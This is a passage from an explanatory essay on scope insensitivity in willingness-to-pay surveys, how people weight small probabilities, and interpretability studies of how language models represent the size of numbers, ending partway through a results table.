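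Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight. When people considered only one of these cases and saw pictures of the victims, they gave more to the single child than to the group, but when they had to choose between the two, they favored the group. Their stronger feeling for one child evidently didn't reflect a considered view that one child matters more than eight.

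The Herrin data also suggest that people respond more to the size of a risk reduction when they can compare it with others. Each household valued three reductions and knew in advance that there would be three. Within the two groups, the elasticities from the smallest reduction to the largest are 0.52 and 0.82. Between the groups, the elasticities are only 0.34 for the smallest reductions, 0.36 for the middle ones and 0.33 for the largest. The range from 1.33 to 8.93 deaths per 100,000 covers all of the second group's reductions, so the difference is not simply because people respond more strongly to larger risks.

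The first group even offered more for some reductions than the second group offered for larger ones. The first group offered $23.73 to avoid 1.33 deaths per 100,000, the largest reduction they saw, while the second offered $15.23 to avoid 2.43, the smallest they saw. Carson and Mitchell attribute this to strategy, since people who want a particular filter have a reason to exaggerate the differences between the options. We would also expect this result if people judge a reduction partly by its rank among the options they see. The order of the questions had no detectable effect.

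Critics of contingent valuation object that people who are shown several sizes of a benefit may offer more for each larger one just to seem consistent. Carson answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which people valued three successive rises in the water level. They offered more for the second rise than for the first, but much less for the third, which would topple many of the lake's limestone towers. They were clearly considering more than which rise was larger.

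Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, notes in a later foreword to it that shoppers usually see the alternatives before they choose. Survey respondents who see only one size have a harder task than shoppers do. Joint evaluation therefore seems a better guide to which option people prefer. It is a weaker guide to how much they would pay, because the amounts they state depend on which other options they see.

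### The dispute over the scope test

In 1993 a panel of experts chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) on whether surveys could measure nonuse values. The panel cited the bird study and recommended a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of the same good. It considered a survey unreliable if the groups' answers did not change enough with the amount. The panel did not say how much change was enough, and economists have argued about this ever since.

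A year later Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman called insensitivity to scope the "main contingent valuation anomaly." In their view, people who would pay about the same to clean up one lake as five probably have no real preference about the lakes and are not thinking about their budgets. They also said they knew of no comparable tests by supporters of contingent valuation.

Carson found more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts of a good, including 19 in which nonuse values were probably important. He concluded that insensitivity is not inevitable and usually comes from small samples, poor questionnaires or quick interviews. His list is strong evidence that people don't always ignore scope, but much weaker evidence that they respond enough, because a study qualified with any statistically significant difference, however small. For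 example, Schkade and Payne's bird data qualified after Carson's reanalysis, with an elasticity of about 0.15.

One of the stronger cases on the list is Diamond's own survey about developing wilderness in the Rocky Mountain states. People offered an average of $29 to protect one area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area had about a tenth of the total land, so the elasticity is about 0.44.

Carson also cites the wide range of values found in surveys, from $0.65 for a fishing plan to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. This range refutes the joke that every survey yields about $30. But both Kahneman's attitude account and the moral-satisfaction account predict large differences between causes, so the range is weak evidence of whether people respond to different amounts of the same thing.

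Diamond proposed a stricter standard, the add-up test, which checks whether people's valuations are consistent. Carson replies that the size of the difference the test requires depends on strong assumptions. To apply it to the bird study, for example, Diamond had to assume that people care as much about adding a number of birds to the population as about preventing the same number of deaths. Someone who objects to oil companies killing birds would not value the two equally.

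William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train later ran an add-up test, and the answers failed it. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, argues that the failure disappears under other statistical methods and that the data are too noisy to settle the matter. The 95 percent confidence interval for one important value runs from $234 to $2,062. Desvousges and colleagues pointed out a statistical error in Whitehead's first critique, but he maintains that correcting it does not change his conclusion.

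Whitehead proposes asking whether the elasticity is plausible instead of giving a study a pass or fail, and he regards values between 0 and 1 as likely. He rejects the suggested cutoff of 0.2, as Dugstad and colleagues do, and also one of 0.5. His approach improves on asking only about statistical significance because it draws attention to the size of the response. But a range from 0 to 1 excludes almost no results, and it includes the bird study's elasticity of 0.02.

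Many of the researchers in this debate had worked for one side in a lawsuit. Exxon paid for the bird study and the wilderness survey, and BP paid for a 2017 book of criticism that includes the later add-up test. Carson helped run the state of Alaska's survey of the Exxon Valdez damage, and Whitehead worked for Florida in its case against BP. These ties are a reason to look closely at everyone's choices of data and tests, though both sides accept the figures behind the elasticities above.

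### Whether low sensitivity can be reasonable

Limited budgets, which economists often cite to defend low elasticities, don't fully explain these offers. If a household offered $80 for 2,000 birds, a proportional offer for 200,000 would be $8,000 a year, which few could afford. But most households could have doubled their offer to $160, which would have raised the elasticity from 0.02 to 0.15. A tight budget also can't explain why the offer for 2,000 birds was so high, since people offered $88 for 200,000 birds, and at that rate 2,000 would be worth 88 cents.

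Each extra bird may also be worth less than the last, but the value would have to fall very quickly to explain the bird results. The first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each on average, and the next 198,000 added only $8 in total, or about a thousandth as much per bird. Someone who cares about the survival of the population might see little difference between losing 0.02 percent and losing 2 percent of it, but would have little reason to offer $80 to prevent either loss.

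A better defense is that some people wanted the regulation itself. If they cared about making companies cover dangerous ponds, all three groups were offered the same thing. Carson describes a related problem in surveys about habitats, where people may assume that buying land for two endangered species will also protect three others that live there. In such cases, responses are flat because people understand the offer differently than the researchers intended. We can't tell from the bird study how many people thought this way.

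Diminishing value is much more convincing for wilderness areas, as it is for lakes, so the wilderness survey's elasticity of 0.44 is no clear sign of error. The argument works less well for small risks of death. Suppose a person with income y has a chance p of dying this year, and let u(y) be the value they place on being alive with that income, counting death as zero. The most they should pay, W, to reduce the risk by δ leaves them exactly as well off as before:

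(1 − p) × u(y) = (1 − p + δ) × u(y − W)

When W is small, u(y − W) is about u(y) − W × u′(y), where u′(y) is the value of an extra dollar. Substituting this and dropping the tiny product of δ and W gives

W = δ × u(y) / [(1 − p) × u′(y)]

Only δ changes on the right side of the equation, so W is proportional to the reduction in risk and the elasticity is 1. The approximation should be very good, because the largest reduction in Herrin was less than 1 in 10,000 and the mean offers were below $50 a year. Cancers from trihalomethanes take 20 to 30 years to appear, and this delay might lower the offers, but it would lower them all by the same factor. Carson and Mitchell themselves say that, in theory, the response should be nearly proportional over a fairly large range of small risks.

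In one of Carson and Mitchell's models of the Herrin answers, the implied value of preventing one death falls from $3.5 million for the smallest risk reduction to $113,000 for the largest. Taken at face value, these figures have the odd implication that governments would get 31 times as much benefit per life saved by removing tiny risks from many people as by removing larger risks from fewer people. Carson and Mitchell treat this as a real implication of people's preferences. It could just as well result from compression, because people who can't tell small risks apart will offer too much to reduce the smallest ones.

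People may also doubt that a program will deliver what it promises. If they multiply its value by the chance that it works, and they think large programs are less likely to work, their offers will rise more slowly than the promised benefits. This probably happened in a survey in which people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75 percent of them. But for doubt alone to explain the offers for birds, someone who valued each bird equally and was certain that the covers would save 2,000 would have to think there was only a 1.1 percent chance that they would save 200,000. Such doubt is hard to explain, since the covers were the same. In Herrin, people would have to think a reduction of 2.43 deaths per 100,000 was only about 7 percent as likely as one of 0.04. Interviewers told them that the authorities were not worried about the risk, which may have made the larger figures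 harder to believe, but a gap that wide seems unlikely.

Some respondents may not have been paying attention. Whitehead reports that Edward Leamer and Josh Lustig analyzed a survey about endangered marine species and found that only about a quarter of respondents fully considered both costs and benefits. Inattention could explain many flat responses, particularly from shoppers filling in a questionnaire at a mall, but it would not make those responses reasonable. It is a less likely explanation for Herrin, where interviews took half an hour and sensitivity was still well below proportional.

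People's answers in the refugee and grant experiments are the hardest to defend. Neither limited budgets nor diminishing value explains why the same 4,500 lives should be worth less in a larger camp. Aid might be more likely to keep a small camp functioning, but that wouldn't justify the answers about the grant, where the institute had to save 11 times as many people to earn the same money.

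## How people treat small probabilities

The households in Herrin had to value reductions in risk of a few deaths per 100,000 people. Chances that small are hard to judge partly because the percentage scale is evenly spaced, which puts all small chances close together near zero. On a one-meter line from 0 to 100 percent, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is one millimeter from the left end, and a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 is a thousandth of a millimeter from it. The first is 1,000 times as likely, but the two differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

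A logarithmic scale separates these chances but puts 99.9 and 99.9999 percent at almost the same point, even though the chance of failure is 1,000 times higher at 99.9 percent. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), separate chances at both ends. They are −13.8 at 1 in 1,000,000, −6.9 at 1 in 1,000, 0 at 50 percent, 6.9 at 99.9 percent and 13.8 at 99.9999 percent. The scale matters in practice because people's estimates of the chance of human extinction depend heavily on the answer format.

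### The weighting curve

Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. It replaces each probability p in an expected-value calculation with a weight w(p). People usually give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so a graph of w(p) looks like an inverted S. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that this can explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

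Tversky and Kahneman suggested a formula for the curve in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1 percent chance of a gain, the numerator is 0.01^0.61 = 0.060 and the denominator is (0.060 + 0.994)^1.64 = 1.09, so the weight is 5.5 percent. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another common formula in 1998, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α often set near 0.65.

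| Probability | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman (γ = 0.61) | Weight, Prelec (α = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.36% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001% | 0.022% | 0.40% |
| Largest weight divided by smallest (true ratio 10,000) | 253 | 17 |
| Orders of magnitude that survive, out of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

For small p, the denominator in Tversky and Kahneman's formula is close to 1, so the weight is roughly p^0.61, which has an elasticity of 0.61. In Prelec's formula, the elasticity falls as p shrinks, from 0.38 at 1 percent to 0.26 at one in a million. The two formulas give nearly the same weight at 1 percent, but at one in a million Prelec's weight is about 18 times as large.

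Hardly any data show which is closer to the truth. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) note that laboratory studies of rare events mostly use probabilities of 5 percent or more, and the smallest they found was about 0.5 percent. The weights for 0.01 and 0.0001 percent are therefore extrapolations. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight, which no single smooth curve can describe. Describing even one person's decisions may take more than one curve. *Exaggerated Risk* reports five experiments in which decisions about insurance required a different curve from decisions about money gambles.

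The curve also covers only how people treat probabilities they are given. When people have to estimate a probability themselves, their estimates may already be compressed. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. If someone's estimates had an elasticity of 0.5 and they weighted those estimates with an elasticity of 0.61, the combined elasticity would be about 0.3, so a difference of four orders of magnitude would shrink to about 1.2.

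### Deriving the curve from noise

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, explain the inverted S with the same kind of reasoning that explains shrinkage. In their model, a probability p produces a noisy signal in the brain:

m = F(p) + ε

Here F is an increasing function and ε is a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The person combines the signal with a prior (their expectations about which probabilities are common) and averages the probabilities that could have produced that signal. Where F is steep, similar probabilities produce clearly different signals, so F′(p)/σ measures how precisely the person registers probabilities near p.

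The average estimate can differ from the true probability p for three reasons. Probabilities are bounded, so near zero the true value has little room to be lower, which pushes estimates up. Precision also varies across the range of probabilities, and estimates shift toward the region where it is lower, because a wider range of probabilities there could have produced the signal. Finally, the prior pulls estimates toward common values, as in ordinary shrinkage.

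If people registered all probabilities equally precisely, the boundaries would distort estimates most at 0 and 1. But the inverted S has no distortion at those points. Tong and colleagues infer that precision must be U-shaped, with peaks near 0 and 1 and a low in the middle. Log-odds are one example of such a code. If F(p) is the log-odds of p, all probabilities are equally common and the noise is small, the average error is approximately

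2σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

With σ = 0.4, people would on average judge a 10 percent chance to be about 12 percent, a 50 percent chance to be 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance to be about 88 percent.

For very small p, this formula multiplies every probability by the same factor, 1 + 2σ², or 1.32 in the example. This inflates small probabilities but doesn't compress them, because the ratios between them stay the same. The ratios are preserved because pure log-odds become infinitely precise near zero, which Tong and colleagues consider biologically implausible. The precision they inferred from people's answers was finite near both 0 and 1. With finite precision, chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 produce almost the same signal, so people could hardly tell them apart.

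To test the model, Tong and colleagues reanalyzed data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of a few hundred dots were a certain color, 75 of whom had also priced 165 lotteries by choosing repeatedly between a lottery and a sure amount. A third data set contained 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. They fitted a flexible model, with both the prior and the precision estimated from the data, and compared it with models that assumed uniform precision, a form of log-odds, or precision that matched the prior. They also compared it with older formulas, including Prelec's for the choices between gambles.

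The flexible model did best in all three tasks, even after a penalty for each of its parameters, of which there are at least 403. It also best predicted answers that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The precision it estimated was U-shaped in every task, although the model did not require that shape. For the dots, a model with a limited form of log-odds fitted about as well, so the shape seems to matter more than the exact formula.

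In a new experiment, 26 people estimated proportions of dots that clustered around two values, one on each side of 50 percent. Their estimates moved toward both values, as the flexible model predicts if people learn which proportions are common. A model that ties precision to the prior wrongly predicted that estimates would move away from those values. People's expectations changed within a single session, while their precision stayed U-shaped. This suggests that a value such as γ = 0.61 partly reflects the probabilities people have recently seen.

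This is good evidence about probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, but the dots and the priced lotteries included none smaller. The researchers also represented precision at only 200 points, about half a percentage point apart, which is too coarse to show what happens at 1 in 10,000. The lottery data also can't show whether people misperceived a stated probability or, as Enke and colleagues would suggest, read it correctly but weren't sure how to respond.

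### Telling small risks apart

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied much smaller probabilities by telling people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, people who each saw only one risk offered the same average insurance premium whether it was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. They also offered about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. People were less sensitive than either curve in the table predicts, assuming premiums are proportional to the weights its formulas give. The offer for 1 in 100,000 would then be about 17 times the offer for 1 in 10,000,000 under Tversky and Kahneman's curve and about three times under Prelec's.

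People needed fairly rich context before they could judge differences between small probabilities. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman concluded that people need to see other risky situations, such as car accidents, described on the probability scale so that they can draw on their own feelings about those risks. This fits Hsee's explanation of scope neglect.

Showing people two probabilities together is not enough to make them value the difference in proportion. Sunstein cites a survey in which more than 40 percent of respondents offered to pay the same amount for very different reductions in their risk of death, although they had seen the different risks together. In another study, people offered only 20 percent more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000 (an elasticity of 0.17), although they could presumably tell which reduction was larger.

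Doubt about the figures could justify some of this flatness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The possible mistake adds about 1 in 1,000,000 to any small risk the experts state. A stated risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes 11 in 1,000,000, and a stated risk of 1 in 10,000,000 becomes 1.1 in 1,000,000. This person should treat the first risk as ten times the second, although the stated risks differ by a factor of 100, and would need much stronger doubts to justify paying equal premiums for the two.

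### Emotion and probability neglect

In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee tested whether people pay less attention to probability when an outcome provokes strong feelings. They asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to state how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Different people considered different probabilities. Sunstein reports these median answers:

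| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 0.63 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 0.08 |

With Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.69 for losses, the weighting curve predicts the answers about money well, giving $0.79 and $18.90. But it implies that people would pay about 4 percent as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock as to avoid a 99 percent chance, and they offered 70 percent as much. Emotion may not be the only reason for the difference. People know what $20 is worth to them, but few have any idea what avoiding a shock is worth, and someone who is unsure might name a modest sum whatever the probability.

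Sunstein introduced the term probability neglect for the tendency to focus on a bad outcome and give too little weight to how likely it is, especially when emotions are intense. People who neglect probability respond weakly to it even when they know the right number, so this differs from overestimating the probability of a vivid event. Feelings may be less sensitive to probability than actions are. In one study that Sunstein describes, the probability of a loss affected the prices people would pay for risky investments but had little effect on how worried they said they were.

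In his own experiment, Sunstein varied how vividly he described the same outcome. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the average offer rose from $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger, an elasticity of 0.44. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, an elasticity of 0.26.

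These two increases were similar in dollars, at $123 and $108, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The gruesome description added $62 to the average offer for the smaller risk and $47 for the larger. Adding similar amounts to both offers lowers the elasticity even if people care almost as much about the extra risk as before. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that emotion makes people ignore probability, but it shows low sensitivity with both descriptions.

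Peter Sandman and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, which doesn't. According to Sunstein, outrage affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Comparisons with ordinary levels of risk reduced the effect of outrage, but it still mattered nearly as much as a 2,000-fold difference in risk.

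### Ignoring a risk or inflating it

People sometimes make opposite errors about the same small probability. In insurance experiments by Gary McClelland and colleagues, many people offered nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, while others offered far more than the expected loss. Averaging the offers can hide this split. If four people in five offer nothing and the fifth offers 25 times the expected loss, the average offer is five times the expected loss, which looks like ordinary overweighting even though nobody offered that amount.

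Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, attribute the low offers to people treating the probability as zero, and excessive precautions to a gut reaction to any risk at all. Which error people make depends largely on whether something brings the risk to their attention. Personal experience usually doesn't. Someone who lives for 20 years in a place with a 1 percent annual chance of flooding has an 82 percent chance of never seeing a flood there. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, report that people tend to underweight small probabilities they learn from experience but often overweight those they read about. Only 17 percent of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance.

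People may also ignore a risk because they consider too short a period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argue that the danger of any single car trip may be too small to worry a driver. People are more willing to wear a seat belt when they hear that they have a one in three chance of a serious accident in 50 years of driving than when they hear that the chance is 0.00001 per trip. Over about 40,000 trips, these are the same risk:

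1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000 = 0.33

In six experiments with real incentives, Chaudhry and colleagues found that showing people a risk over a longer period made them more likely to protect themselves, even after they had seen the results of many earlier choices. But people were less sensitive to the size of the probability when the period was longer.

Vivid examples push people toward giving small probabilities too much weight. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, even though the latter covers terrorism too. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

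People also give a small risk a lot of weight when the alternative has no risk. *Probabilistic Insurance* reports that people want more than 20 percent off the premium to accept a 1 percent chance that their insurer won't pay. Under standard economic assumptions, a discount of about 1 percent should be enough.

Perfors and Van Dam tested the effect of a riskless alternative directly. They gave 519 people between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and asked them to choose between two gambles. When one gamble had a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all their points and the other had no such risk, people slightly preferred the other. When both gambles could lose everything, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for one and 15 times that for the other, most people chose the riskier one, which offered larger gains. People noticed whether a risk was present but paid little attention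 to its size. They evidently hadn't rounded the risk to zero, or they would have chosen the riskier gamble in the first case too.

The riskier gamble had the higher expected value for people with fewer than 5,000 points, so choosing it wasn't always a mistake. In a second experiment with 485 people, Perfors and Van Dam made the chances of losing everything ten times larger, which gave the safer gamble a much higher expected value for everyone. A small majority still chose the riskier gamble when both gambles carried a chance of losing everything. But they had at most 70 cents to lose, and they might have thought harder about a real catastrophe.

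Ignoring a tiny risk is sometimes sensible for one person, who has limited time and many other risks to consider, but it is much harder to justify for a government. In Sunstein's example, 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk, which amounts to 400 expected victims.

Some philosophers nevertheless defend a general rule of rounding very small probabilities down to zero, because expected value can otherwise favor a tiny chance of an enormous payoff over a large and certain benefit. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists objections to the rule, including that it ignores important outcomes and that any cutoff is arbitrary. The seat belt case illustrates both. A driver who rounds the 0.00001 chance of a serious accident to zero before every trip never has a reason to wear a seat belt, but one who considers 50 years of driving together does, because the chance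 over that period is one in three.

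## How language models represent the size of a number

People see and hear quantities before they can read numerals, but a language model trained only on text has to learn about quantities from words and digits. Researchers have examined the internal representations of such models to see whether they still develop a scale for size, and whether that scale spaces large numbers more closely than small ones, as people's seems to.

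### From digits to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, the pieces of text in its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes this as the common choice in modern models. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit, and so does Google's Gemma, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025). Llama 3 therefore receives 718000000 as three tokens and 718000000000 as four, while Mistral receives them as nine and twelve. Both models have to learn from text that three extra zeros make a number 1,000 times larger.

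Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), the list has 4,096 entries. It passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it:

new list = old list + g(lists for this token and all earlier tokens)

A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Because g draws on earlier tokens, the hidden state of the last "000" can contain information about the "718". After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

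In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues tested how much of a long number can be recovered from the hidden state of its last token. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they recovered the second-to-last token with 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of a billion or more, and was close to zero for the token five places back. The model may still have access to those earlier tokens, because later layers can attend to their hidden states.

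### Reading a size with a probe

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to hidden states to predict something about the input. A linear probe for size gives each entry h of the hidden state a weight w and adds up the results:

predicted log₂ x = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights using some numbers and test the formula on others. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) did this for addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, they mostly reflected how many digits a number had, and by the middle layers they were much closer to its value. But fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 percent of the true value, so the formulas recovered a number's rough size much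 better than its exact value.

Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the logarithm of each number because the raw values varied too widely to fit reliably. They found a linear relation between the hidden state and the logarithm, which is compatible with logarithmic spacing but doesn't establish it. A hidden state with thousands of entries can contain one direction that follows x and another that follows log x, and a probe will find whichever one researchers fit it to. The result therefore doesn't show how models space numbers, although later researchers took it as evidence that the spacing is even.

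### Logarithmic or linear spacing

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tried to measure the spacing without assuming its form. They gave six small models numbers close to successive powers of ten. They then used principal component analysis, which doesn't use the numbers' values, to find the direction along which the hidden states varied most. Along that direction, they estimated β, the factor by which the gap between neighboring powers of ten grows at each step. β is 10 if the spacing is linear, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, and 1 if the spacing is logarithmic.

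The estimates for the six models ranged from 0.54 to 1.33. Even 1.33 is close to logarithmic, since it matches a power curve with an exponent of log 1.33, or 0.12. A second method, which looks for a direction related to the numbers' actual values, gave estimates from 1.15 to 14.87, with Mistral's rising from 1.05 to 14.87. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that this method hides the compression. Another possibility is that both directions exist in the same hidden states, in which case the spacing that matters is the one the model uses.

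Length is another possible explanation. A number gains one digit with each power of ten, so a model that tracked only length would look logarithmic in this test. The researchers repeated the test with random strings of letters. In every model, numbers lined up along a single direction more strongly than letter strings did. In Pythia, though, the letter strings also fell largely in order, and their β was 0.53, compared with 0.54 for numbers. Length could therefore account for part of the pattern in some models.

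### Digits and waves

Levy and Geva noticed that when models get arithmetic wrong, their answers tend to be close to the right answer in digits but not in value. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. They also asked Llama 3 8B to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units differed, 97 percent when the tens differed and 92 percent when the hundreds differed.

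Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found in 1967 that people take less time to say which of two digits is larger when the difference is bigger. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes this distance effect as one of the signs of a logarithmic mental number line. Models have no comparable reaction time, so researchers look at their errors or confidence instead. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3's confidence was too high in direct comparisons of numbers for the effect to appear.

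Levy and Geva suspected that models store each digit separately. They fitted probes that map each digit d to the point (cos 2πd/10, sin 2πd/10) on a circle. With one circle per digit, they recovered every digit of 91 percent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. With a single circle for the whole value, they recovered fewer than 1 percent. On a digit's circle, 9 is next to 0, so distance is a poor guide to difference in size, and the size of a number also depends on which place each digit occupies.

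The researchers then edited Llama's hidden states by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, and about half of its answers came close. This is good evidence that the circles affect answers, but other representations of size may affect them too.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found a related code made of waves. It represents a number n by points on several circles with different periods T:

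(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

Language models can represent a number as positions on several circles, like the hands of a clock. A circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and one with a period of 1,000 gives the rough position between 0 and 999. Enough circles together identify the number exactly. A probe based on waves read the numbers 0 to 999 from their embeddings almost perfectly in most of the models tested, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and did better than linear and logarithmic probes. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B even though that model got 99.95 percent of additions right, so a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

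Finding wave patterns in a model doesn't show that the model can use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. An older kind of neural network showed a stronger period-10 pattern than a modern one trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the older network's embeddings.

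A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a system stores each number from 0 to 999 as its last digit plus 100 times the remaining digits, so that 57 becomes 507 and 58 becomes 508. The last digit creates a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. But the stored values lie on a line, which a linear classifier with ten categories can cut into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten last digits about equally often. The classifier can therefore identify the last digit at most 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

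### Numbers as text

These methods all need access to a model's internals, which companies don't provide for closed models. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, instead asked six models, including 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar two numbers are. They covered every pair from 0 to 999 and compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was edit distance, the number of characters that have to change to turn one number into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200. The other was numerical:

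distance = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

For positive numbers, numerical distance is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. On average, numerical distance by itself explained 61 percent of the variation in the ratings, edit distance by itself explained 21 percent, and the two together explained 73 percent. Labeling the numbers as integers weakened the influence of spelling but didn't remove it. The ratings provide little information about large differences, because numerical distance is 0.99 for a hundredfold difference and 0.999 for a thousandfold one. A model that follows this measure gives both pairs nearly the same rating.

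The way a number is written can also affect a model's decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told models that they needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and could choose a test tube with 685, which shares more digits with 785, or one with 791, which is closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37 percent of such problems, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o, the rates were 0.02 and 0.41 percent.

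### Testing models with methods from psychology

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried to settle the dispute about spacing in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. The main tests used versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with extra training to follow instructions. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences, along with 19 durations from a second to a year and 14 distances from a meter to 1,000 kilometers. He measured how far apart the hidden states were for each pair of amounts and compared the results with two predictions:

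- linear: distance = a + b × |x − y|
- logarithmic: distance = a + b × |log x − log y|

The logarithmic prediction fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and the last 16 layers of each model. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic prediction explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in the distances between numbers, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the linear one. A power curve fitted to the numbers had an exponent of about 0.01, which gives it almost the same shape as a logarithm. For durations, a power curve fitted better than a logarithm in 13 of the 32 combinations.

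The number of digits probably doesn't explain this result. All but one of the 26 numbers are single tokens in Llama, and a number's logarithm explained much more of the variation than its digit count did. But the numbers stop at 1,000, so the experiment doesn't show how models space numbers in the millions and billions.

The results for durations and distances are harder to interpret because the amounts were in mixed units. Hidden states were more similar for different amounts in the same unit than for equal amounts in different units. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a model that mainly distinguished the unit words and knew their order could appear to represent duration logarithmically. This would resemble how some people treat "million," "billion" and "trillion" as evenly spaced.

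Cacioli also counted about 6 million whole numbers in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their frequency followed a power law with an exponent of 0.77, so a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often. Cacioli considers this close enough to the 1/x pattern for efficient coding to explain the logarithmic spacing. But with an exponent of 0.77, a scale that used all its levels equally often would place each number x at a position proportional to x^0.23, which is less compressed than the scale he measured, whose exponent was 0.01. He didn't train models on text with different number frequencies, so the evidence is only a correlation.

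### From representation to answers

Cacioli next asked the models which of two amounts was larger. He mixed formats, as in "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", to prevent them from comparing digits. He later ran the tests with numbers on a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose spacing was also logarithmic. The Weber fraction in the table is the relative difference a model needs to tell two amounts apart fairly reliably. For people comparing numbers, it is usually 0.10 to 0.25.

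| Model | Correct, mixed formats | Weber fraction | Correct, digits | Correct, durations | Correct, distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 99.9% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | 50.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
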